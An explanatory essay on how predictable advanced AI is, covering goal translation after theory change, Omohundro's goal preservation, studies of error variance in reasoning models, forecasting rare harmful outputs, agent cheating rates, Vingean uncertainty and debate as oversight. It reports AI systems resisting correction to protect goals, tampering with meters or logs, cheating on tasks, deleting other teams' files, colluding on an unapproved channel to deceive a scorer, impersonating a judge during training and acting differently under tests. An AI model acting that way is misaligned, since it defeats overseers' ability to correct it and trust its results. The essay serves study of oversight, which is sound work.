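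He tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four places and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation in ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1 and every other place scored 0, as most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same translation would have given the new second place a score of 1 and the middle place a score of about one half.

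The corridor is an easy case because the two models are so similar. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Designers can avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since a new theory does not change them. But if the company's goal is "the meter reads full", tampering with the meter may be easier for the system. De Blanc rejects sensor-based goals because designers care about the world, and a signal is only a proxy for it.

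Such changes of theory have not caused people much trouble. Thermostats kept the same purpose when physicists accepted quantum mechanics, because temperature means much the same as before in an ordinary room. But near absolute zero the two theories differ about whether making something as cold as possible also stops its atoms from moving. In classical physics it does, but in quantum physics some motion always remains, so "make it cold" and "stop the atoms" become different goals. A system that pursues its goal to extremes is more likely than people are to reach conditions where different translations of the goal into the new theory disagree.

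### Would the system protect its goal?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most goal-directed systems will try to keep their goals. Suppose a system has the goal of storing energy and considers replacing it with the goal of having a light battery. It expects to store 100 kilowatt-hours a night if it keeps its present goal and 60 if it switches. It evaluates both outcomes by its present goal, so it rejects the change. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as when a different goal would give the system an advantage in dealing with others.

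If Omohundro is right, designers can expect a capable system's goal to stay the same for a long time, even when they cannot predict its actions. But the system could compare 100 with 60 only because it had a clear measure of success, which an ontological crisis removes. His argument gives the system whose goal involved electric fluid a strong reason to translate that goal carefully, but no way to know which translation would preserve it.

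Goal protection could also make a bad translation permanent. Once the system has adopted surplus charge as its goal, it will evaluate the engineers' corrections by how much charge they produce, and it will have a reason to resist them. A controller that aims at an empty outage log would have the same reason to resist a better goal.

A system risks an ontological crisis each time it adopts a new theory, and thinking alone can produce new theories, as Einstein showed. Extra hours of thinking do not create this risk by themselves, since a system could spend a year improving its calculations within the same physics and keep all its concepts. But a system that may think about any subject will probably replace more of its concepts than one that sticks to battery chemistry. More thinking might also help it find a better translation, or notice that its instruction has become ambiguous. It could then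 ask what the company meant, if its goal still gives it a reason to care about the answer.

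## Does longer reasoning make today's models less predictable?

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, said of AI at a conference in Vancouver that "the more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* gives as examples AlphaGo's move 37 and chess programs that even the best human players cannot predict. Leading models now often write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so researchers can test the claim.

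"Less predictable" can mean more surprising or less consistent. Suppose the battery company sends its system the same request 30 times. If the system recommends the same strange electrolyte every time, only the first answer surprises the engineers. If it recommends a different electrolyte almost every time, engineers who have read 29 answers still can't predict the thirtieth. Sutskever's examples are about surprising answers, while most measurements on today's models are about inconsistent ones, which arise partly because the models choose their words at random.

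### Consistent and scattered mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they get something wrong. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

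The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from each model. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three answers with each, so some of the variation comes from the prompt rather than chance.

They then split each model's error into two parts. Take a question with four options, where A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so that A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is its squared distance from the correct one, which is 2 for any wrong answer. Averaged over many runs, it splits exactly:

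Error = squared bias + variance

Squared bias is the squared distance between the correct answer and the average of all the model's answers. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and that average. Three invented models show how this works:

| How the model answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
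| B, C and D a third of the time each | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model that always answers B and the model that scatters its answers over B, C and D are both wrong every time, but you can predict the next answer from an earlier one only with the first model. The last column shows the study's main measure, the share of error due to variance. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers mainly used a version based on logarithms, and they got similar results with the simpler version shown here.

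The original paper called this share "incoherence", and critics objected that the word suggests a muddled mind with no steady aim. The third model in the table has the highest share even though it is usually right and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. In general, a model that makes one particular mistake in a fraction e of its runs, and is otherwise right, has a share of 1 − e. A model that sabotaged its users' work in the same way once in 1,000 runs would therefore score 99.9%. The revised paper uses the narrower and better term "error-incoherence", but a high score still does not rule out a hidden goal that the model rarely acts on.

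### Longer reasoning goes with more scatter

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. This was true of the science questions, the safety questions and the software repairs, where they counted actions instead. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost every time, but the researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable.

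The result is informative about the kind of mistakes models make on questions that draw long reasoning. Some critics thought it was trivial, because models reason longer about harder questions and naturally make more mistakes on them. Accuracy did fall as reasoning got longer, but more mistakes do not automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. If the third model in the table began answering B every time, its error would rise tenfold and variance's share of it would drop from 90% to 0%.

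It still does not show that longer reasoning causes the scatter. To control for difficulty, the researchers split each model's answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a clearly larger share of variance, though both were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern in software repair when they compared runs with few and many actions.

This is better evidence, but critics pointed out another explanation. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the four options look plausible, while a long one can include some support for all of them. Long chains of thought would then lead to more varied answers because of how the question is built, whichever model was answering. An early mistake may also cause both the length and the variation, since a model may spend a long time trying to recover from it and then give almost any answer.

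### Asking a model to think longer

Researchers can test whether longer reasoning causes unpredictability, or only accompanies it, by changing the amount of reasoning on purpose. Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls roughly how much the model reasons. When Hägele and colleagues raised the budget on the science questions, accuracy improved, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This decrease was much smaller than the increase from naturally short to naturally long runs.

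This counts against the headline claim that longer reasoning makes models less consistent. A user who raised the reasoning budget because a question was important would, if anything, get a slightly more consistent answer. The researchers suspect that larger budgets give models more room to correct mistakes, although companies have not published how their budgets work.

By contrast, Hägele and colleagues cite work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that models' outputs varied more when they were made to continue reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" into their chains of thought. A model interrupted like this may behave differently from one using a reasoning budget it was trained with. The effect of extra reasoning on consistency seems to depend on how one gets the model to do it.

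A model can also use more reasoning to become more consistent, by answering the same question several times and averaging the answers. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same, as expected from statistical theory. If squared bias and variance both start at 1, variance makes up 50% of the error. Averaging four answers lowers the variance to 0.25 and its share of the error to 20%, and averaging 32 lowers its share to 3%. The model does 32 times as much reasoning to produce that last average, which is much easier to predict than a single answer.

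Averaging works best before a system acts. The battery company could compare 32 written recipes and choose the most common one, but it can't average a lithium order that its system has already placed. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, which often can't undo their actions. Small random differences in an agent's work can also build up, because each step starts from the result of the last.

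### Larger models

Larger models did not always make more consistent errors. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the share of error due to variance fell on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones it stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. Results were broadly similar for the Gemma 3 models, but for Llama 3 the share did not rise on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

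Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, so variance can be a larger share of their error even when the variance itself is smaller. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and a large one has 0.1 and 0.2. Variance rises from 40% to 67% of the error, but its size halves. Someone who bets that the model will give the correct answer will win more often with the large one, so for most users the large model is more predictable.

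The researchers also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right target before they learned to move toward it reliably. Critics replied that a small network may stop in the wrong place because it lacks the skill to go further, not because it has the wrong target. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a very capable system would have the right goal.

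The "hot mess" idea began with a small survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who also co-wrote the study. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another group ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fits a single consistent goal. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But people may just find it harder to name a single goal for a government than for an ant, even if the government pursues its many goals effectively.

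### When more thinking makes answers worse

Hägele and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. One of these, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), used tasks designed to produce this effect. Some tasks were simple counting problems with irrelevant details added, which misled some models more as they reasoned longer.

A model's answers can get worse without becoming less predictable. Suppose a question asks how many fruits someone has and also mentions an irrelevant probability of 61%. Longer reasoning might lead a model to use the 61% differently each time, which would make its answers less consistent, or to make the same wrong calculation every time, which would make them more consistent even as they got worse. According to Hägele and colleagues, the earlier studies did not separate these cases.

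All of this work used frontier models from 2025 or earlier. Systems released since then can work on much longer tasks, and their developers may have trained them to recover from mistakes that used to send a run off course. Repeating the budget experiment on these newer systems would be more useful than repeating the comparison of naturally short and long runs, because only the budget experiment changes how long the model thinks.

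### Predicting rates instead of runs

An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Developers can similarly estimate how often an AI agent will make a mistake without knowing in which runs. If an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of 10,000, a test of 100 runs has only a 1% chance of catching it. But in a million independent runs, it will happen about 100 times, and almost certainly between 60 and 140 times.

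Such a rate is hard to estimate when the test is too small to show a single case. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring how probable a bad response to a request is, even if the model almost always refuses. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the model, which can detect probabilities far too small to find by sampling.

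They then look at how the probability for the riskiest request grows as the number of requests increases. If Q(n) is the probability of misbehaviour for the riskiest of n requests, their method assumes that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of getting the harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it halves again with every tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. A developer could see this coming without having observed a single failure.

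Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

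A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across all settings was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. But the usual alternative is to run a small test and assume there won't be any failures later if the test shows none.

The method has stricter requirements than insurance does. The requests in the test have to resemble the ones the model will get later, and attackers can't change their approach when they learn what works. Developers also have to name the behaviour beforehand. Jones and colleagues could measure the chance of a harmful recipe because they knew which recipe to look for. The battery company could estimate how often its system will recommend a banned solvent, but not how often it will do something its engineers haven't thought of.

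### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

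Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so models from the same company can differ widely. A forecaster who knows which model is running can therefore predict cheating much better than one who knows only that it is a frontier AI agent.

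An accurately measured cheating rate doesn't always make a single run predictable. A prediction that GPT-6.2 Astra will not cheat in one of these tests will be right more than 99% of the time, but the same prediction about Grok 4.7 will be right only about half the time. The average over scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model with a rate of about 60% might cheat every time in 15 of the 25 scenarios and never in the other ten, or it might cheat in 60% of runs in every scenario. A forecaster who knew the scenario could predict the model perfectly in the first case but would often be wrong in the second.

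The measured rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. That interval clearly separates Claude from Grok 4.7, but Gemini 4 Neon's measured rate of 8.0% is just above it. Tests can also miss cheating. Researchers at AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in agents' records, and they treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases.

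Rates are most useful when runs are independent, and agents that communicate are less independent. Faisal describes an incident in July in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from each other during a cybersecurity test, but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. If one agent in such a group finds a trick, hundreds of others may use it the same day. Multiplying the number of agents by the rate for an agent working alone could then greatly underestimate how many use the trick.

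These scores don't test Sutskever's claim directly, because Gray Swan compared different models rather than short and long reasoning in the same model. They do show that developers can produce systems that reason at length and still cheat on known tasks at a low, measurable rate.

### From current models to a superintelligence

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will often fail in inconsistent ways that serve no stable goal. Their summary compares such failures to industrial accidents. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They have some reason to extrapolate, because error in language models has often followed simple mathematical trends over large increases in size. But the trends they found with model size differ between easy and hard questions, and a superintelligence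 might find easy what current models find hard.

A system can also have a steady goal and still act differently each time. The battery controller that aims to keep its outage log empty might cut power to the logging device in one run, delete the entries in another and prevent outages in a third. Its actions would look inconsistent even though the log was empty every time. Most of the tests in the study score a final answer, so they would not detect a goal like this unless it affected that answer.

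The researchers make an exception for badly chosen training goals. They worry that as models become more capable, both their random error and their tendency to miss their training goal will shrink toward zero, leaving only the gap between that goal and what the designers wanted. The invented search for cheap batteries works this way. Very short searches almost never pick the design without a fire barrier. As searches get longer, repeated runs first disagree about whether to include the barrier, and then almost always make the same wrong choice to leave it out.

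If a superintelligence is like that, running it 30 times would let the company predict the thirty-first recipe. The engineers would still need to notice the missing fire barrier, and 30 identical recipes might make them less likely to look for it.

Rates would also be harder to forecast, because forecasting them requires many similar cases, and a superintelligence might be used for a few large projects that have never been tried. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently in his tests without planning to. A system that could recognise a test might do the same on purpose, and then the measured rate would apply only to tests.

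## Predicting an agent smarter than the predictor

Gray Swan's tests use tasks that people understand well enough to tell when an agent has cheated. A forecaster would be less intelligent than a superintelligence, and according to Vinge's principle, that alone rules out predicting exactly what the superintelligence will do.

Vinge ran into this problem as a fiction writer. He planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. Arbital's wiki entry *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling that he tried something similar and that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character any amount of money or strength, but not a cleverer plan than the author can think of. At most, the author can spend a month on a plan that the character makes in a second.

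### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned the idea into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of a claim and derives something impossible from it:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

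In line 1, "accurately" has to mean predicting every decision, because someone who misses a few cannot make all the same decisions as the agent. The proof therefore rules out only perfect prediction. It does not rule out a person who correctly predicts 999 decisions out of 1,000.

Perfect prediction is a very high standard. Someone who predicts each of a chess player's moves with 90% accuracy has only a 1.5% chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game. But 90% may be less impressive than it sounds, because some moves are obvious. If a grandmaster's queen has just been captured and the grandmaster can capture a queen in return, even a beginner will probably predict the move. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a statistical model of how often players choose a computer's preferred move. Its main principle is that a match on an obvious move means much less than a match when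 many moves are nearly equal.

The same reasoning supports a more useful conclusion than Yampolskiy's. Someone who always plays the move they expect from Deep Blue will play worse than Deep Blue only where their prediction is wrong, so all of Deep Blue's advantage over them comes from moves they failed to predict. The battery company's engineers might correctly predict 95% of their system's design choices, such as the wiring and the screws. The other 5% would contain everything that makes its battery better than theirs, and possibly something that makes it dangerous.

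Line 3 has a different weakness. A person with a copy of Deep Blue can predict its every move by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this objection by limiting the claim to predictions made "without machine aid", and to domains too complicated for perfect play. But a reader replied that a person could do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true in principle, but at one position a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 380 years to work through the roughly 200 million positions Deep Blue could examine in a second.

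The reader concluded that Deep Blue may only be faster than people, not more intelligent, and that if so, the principle holds only under time constraints. This depends on how one defines intelligence, but designers do have time constraints. They can also use computers to predict a system's decisions. The battery company could run an isolated copy of its system with fixed inputs and random numbers, read what the copy decides, and only then let the original act on the same inputs. The engineers would know the decisions in advance without being as smart as the system. They might still not know what those decisions would lead to, and running the copy would carry whatever risks come from running a superintelligence.

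Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which is about what no single method can decide for all programs, but his proof does not use it.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose you know a little chess and try to guess the next move of the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then that of an ordinary grandmaster, whom Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) calls Mr. G. You can only guess the move that looks best to you, so in any given position you make the same prediction for both. Yet you believe that Kasparov is the better player. According to Yudkowsky, this belief lets you predict the result of a game between them.

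Arbital calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets smarter than the onlooker, the onlooker becomes less sure of the program's actions and more sure of their result. To show that these are separate beliefs, Arbital imagines a second player, RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities.

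White has 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. If you know nothing about chess, you can give each move a probability of 5%, and your probabilities will be perfectly calibrated because exactly one of the 20 gets played. RandomBlue, a player that picks its moves using your probabilities, would then move completely at random and lose to almost anyone. You assign the same probabilities to RandomBlue's next move as to Deep Blue's, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

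A single move shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the program you are playing against can choose between X, which looks solid, and Z, which looks like a blunder. If it plays X, you think it will win 60% of the time. You are 95% sure that Z is a blunder, which would leave it winning 10% of the time, but there is a 5% chance that Z is brilliant and would let it win 90% of the time. Deep Blue can tell which is the case and plays Z if it is brilliant and X if it isn't, so you expect it to play Z with a probability of 5%. RandomBlue plays Z 5% of the time whether Z is brilliant or not. To keep the comparison simple, Deep Blue plays the rest of the game in both cases.

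| | Deep Blue chooses this move | RandomBlue chooses this move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it plays Z | 5% | 5% |
| Its chance of winning before it moves | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Its chance of winning after X | 60% | 60% |
| Its chance of winning after Z | 90% | 14% |

If Deep Blue plays Z, that is bad news for you, because you can infer that Z is brilliant. The same move from RandomBlue is good news, because a random choice gives you no information about the position and Z is still probably a blunder. The 14% is the average of 90% and 10%, weighted by your original 5% and 95%.

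The move probabilities are identical, but they don't include the connection between the move and the facts about the position. One move makes a difference of only about four percentage points, but a game has many moves. If RandomBlue chose every move and had a 5% chance each time of playing something like Z, it would avoid such mistakes for 40 moves in only 13% of games.

This gap exists only because you cannot work out all the consequences of the rules of chess. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes the point with Stockfish 17, a modern chess program. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, you learn something about consequences the rules had already fixed. Someone without any logical uncertainty would have known whether move Z was brilliant and would have learned nothing from Deep Blue's choice.

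Real systems make mistakes, so they fall somewhere between the two players. Suppose a program always plays Z when it is brilliant, but also plays it in 1% of the cases where it is a blunder. If you see it play Z, there is an 84% chance that the move is brilliant. If it instead plays Z in 10% of the cases where it is a blunder, the chance is only 34%. The professional commentators who first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake were reasoning as if AlphaGo were more like the less reliable program.

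The battery engineers should reason the same way when their system recommends an electrolyte that every chemist considers hopeless. If the system is rarely wrong, they have good reason to think the electrolyte will serve the system's objective. Whether that helps the company depends on the objective. If the objective is a low cost on the evaluation sheet, the strange choice is evidence that the electrolyte will look cheap there.

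### When the outcome stays predictable

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. *Belief in Intelligence* says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He doesn't even need to know where they start.

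Readers objected that this is unremarkable. One pointed out that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable even if nobody can say when the heating will switch on. That is a fair point, since even a very simple device can keep correcting its course toward a known target, and the prediction requires nothing more. Another reader mentioned a pinball, which takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. A third explained that the pinball is different because you can work out where it will end up from the probability of every bounce, whereas with Kasparov you also have to know that he is trying to win. A random imitation of the pinball would still end up in the hole, but RandomBlue would not get the same result as the player it imitates.

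How much skill is enough depends on the opposition. Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If a player is rated D points above the opponent, the formula for the player's expected share of the points is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%, and a player with an 800-point lead has 99%, but equally rated players have 50% each. Similarly, if two superintelligences with opposite goals were equally capable, nobody could predict from their goals alone which would succeed.

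A goal also has to be specific enough to determine what the forecaster wants to predict. An article from the Future of Life Institute discusses a surprising feature of AlphaGo's play. Human players trying to win usually build up a visible lead in points, and onlookers expected a strong program to do the same. But AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning, which at its level had little to do with the size of the lead. Onlookers who correctly predicted that it would win were still wrong if they also predicted how a winning position would look.

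The goal "a cheap battery" leaves far more unspecified than "win the game". Yampolskiy notes that any desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, and thinks that most of these are unsafe or have harmful side effects. If the company knows that its system really is trying to minimize the price, it can predict a low price but not the colour of the casing, which hardly affects the price. The engineers can also predict that the system will leave out anything that costs money and isn't in the specification. For example, if the specification requires the battery to last ten years, they should not count on it lasting eleven.

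The company can therefore foresee many side effects of a known goal by listing everything it values and asking what protecting each item would cost. Suppose a solvent would save three cents per battery but would seep into wells when the casing cracks. An engineer who thinks of groundwater can predict the problem and add a rule against it. The company still can't predict side effects on things nobody thought to list.

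Some predictions are possible even if the agent's goal is unknown. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine. They might recognize its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry power without knowing what the power was for. Agents with very different goals tend to need the same things, such as energy, a tendency called instrumental convergence. In the comment that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom similarly predicted that a superintelligence would colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The battery company could likewise predict that its system might try to get more computing time, whatever it planned to use it for.

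The company could also infer the goal from the results so far. If everything the system has done has made batteries cheaper, its next action probably will too. But past results can fit more than one goal, as with the controller whose goal might have been to keep the village lit or to keep the outage log empty. An inferred goal is least reliable in new situations, where the company most needs a prediction.

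### Plans nobody would recognize

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. This is often harmless, because people may understand a strategy as soon as they see it. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might never have thought of running river water over the surfaces inside, but would have seen at once why it worked.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* contrasts this with showing the same person a drawing of an air conditioner. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Someone who had never heard of electricity or of the link between pressure and temperature would have no reason to expect the machine in the drawing to cool anything. According to *Strong uncontainability*, an agent is strongly uncontainable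 if it has strategies that people would not expect to work, even if they knew the exact strategy, unless someone also taught them the missing facts.

History gives some reason to expect such strategies from a superintelligence. People in the tenth century could not have foreseen the technology of the twentieth, even though people in both centuries had the same kind of brain. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to know every law that matters. In some areas, such as human psychology, people also keep discovering tricks that nobody expected to work.

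In other areas, people know enough to rule things out. Chemists can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reactions. *Strong uncontainability* also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, which is weak evidence that even the most powerful agents cannot achieve it. An agent can therefore be strongly uncontainable in one area and not in another. The company has more reason to expect incomprehensible plans in its system's negotiations with suppliers than in its choice of screws.

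Simple closed games are an exception. A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. Its exact move might be hard to guess when several are equally good, but the result would still be predictable. Arbital adds that this is true only if the agent cannot act outside the game. If it could turn some of its transistors into a radio and get onto the internet, it could pay a bystander to punch the human player. The evolved circuits that picked up radio waves from nearby computers show that the boundary of a task can be less secure than it looks.

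A less capable system can also surprise people by searching where they don't look, so surprise doesn't prove superior intelligence. One example is the simulated creatures that scored well by falling over.

A person from the eleventh century could test the air conditioner without understanding it, by switching it on and feeling the air. But for much of the twentieth century, many air conditioners contained chlorofluorocarbons, and this test would not have shown that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists didn't warn of that danger until 1974. The battery company would have a similar problem if it tested a recipe it didn't understand, because a test can show that a battery works but reveals only the side effects it measures.

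### Judging what one could not predict

Judging a plan often takes less ability than predicting it. Nobody had predicted the factors of RSA-896, but anyone with a computer could check them. For plans that are harder to check, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, decides who is right. The method relies on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

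Debate can help a judge who could never do the whole task alone. Suppose two debaters give different totals for a list of a million numbers. Each then states a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to that debater's total. Since the totals differ, the debaters must disagree about at least one half, and they repeat the procedure with that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. Few disagreements about batteries could be divided this neatly, so researchers have tested debate on other kinds of questions.

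*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on difficult questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but a tool showed the judges whether quotations from it were genuine. Each question had two possible answers. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after a debate, while human judges improved from 60% to 88%. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, brought AI judges to only 54% and human judges to 78%. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate.

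These debaters had an advantage because they had read the story, not because they were smarter. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and other fields where nothing was hidden from the judge. Weaker AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all nine tasks. But when no text was hidden, the judges did little or no better with debate than when they answered alone. Worryingly, when the adviser in consultancy could choose which answer to defend, judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers.

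*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the system being overseen is 400 general Elo points stronger than its overseer, and less often if the gap were wider.

### Newer debate experiments

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain why the earlier results were mixed. In its experiments, a strong model answered programming and logic problems, a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings, judges did clearly better than they did with a single adviser, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. In one of these pairings, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while the debating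 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could solve 62.5%. Debate can therefore help a weak judge on problems that it mostly cannot solve.

The other two pairings showed no benefit. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it could read the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows more than the judge and the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. Five pairings are too few to make this more than a plausible hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues also found that more rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

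*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, used human judges. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy was about 50% after a conversation with a single adviser.

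This is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than two times in five, where a coin toss would be wrong half the time. They did much worse than the judges in the science-fiction experiment, who scored 88% but could often settle the matter with a genuine quotation. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to the more confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judgments were that confident.

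AI judges knew much more about the topics at the start and benefited less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also gave some AI judges true or false beliefs and let them discuss their verdicts in panels. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge that disagreed with the other two gave in more often when it was right (25.8% of the time) than when it was wrong (17.7%). The pattern was reversed in panels of different models, so a company that uses AI judges should probably not use several copies of one model.

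### Training against a weaker judge

All these experiments used debate to judge finished models. If developers also use the verdicts to train a model, the model can learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers.

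Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the answers got worse. The model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, and was doing so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. Adding a critic, the same model rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also did not collapse afterwards, which matters more than the higher peak because developers who have no correct answers to compare with can't tell when to stop training.

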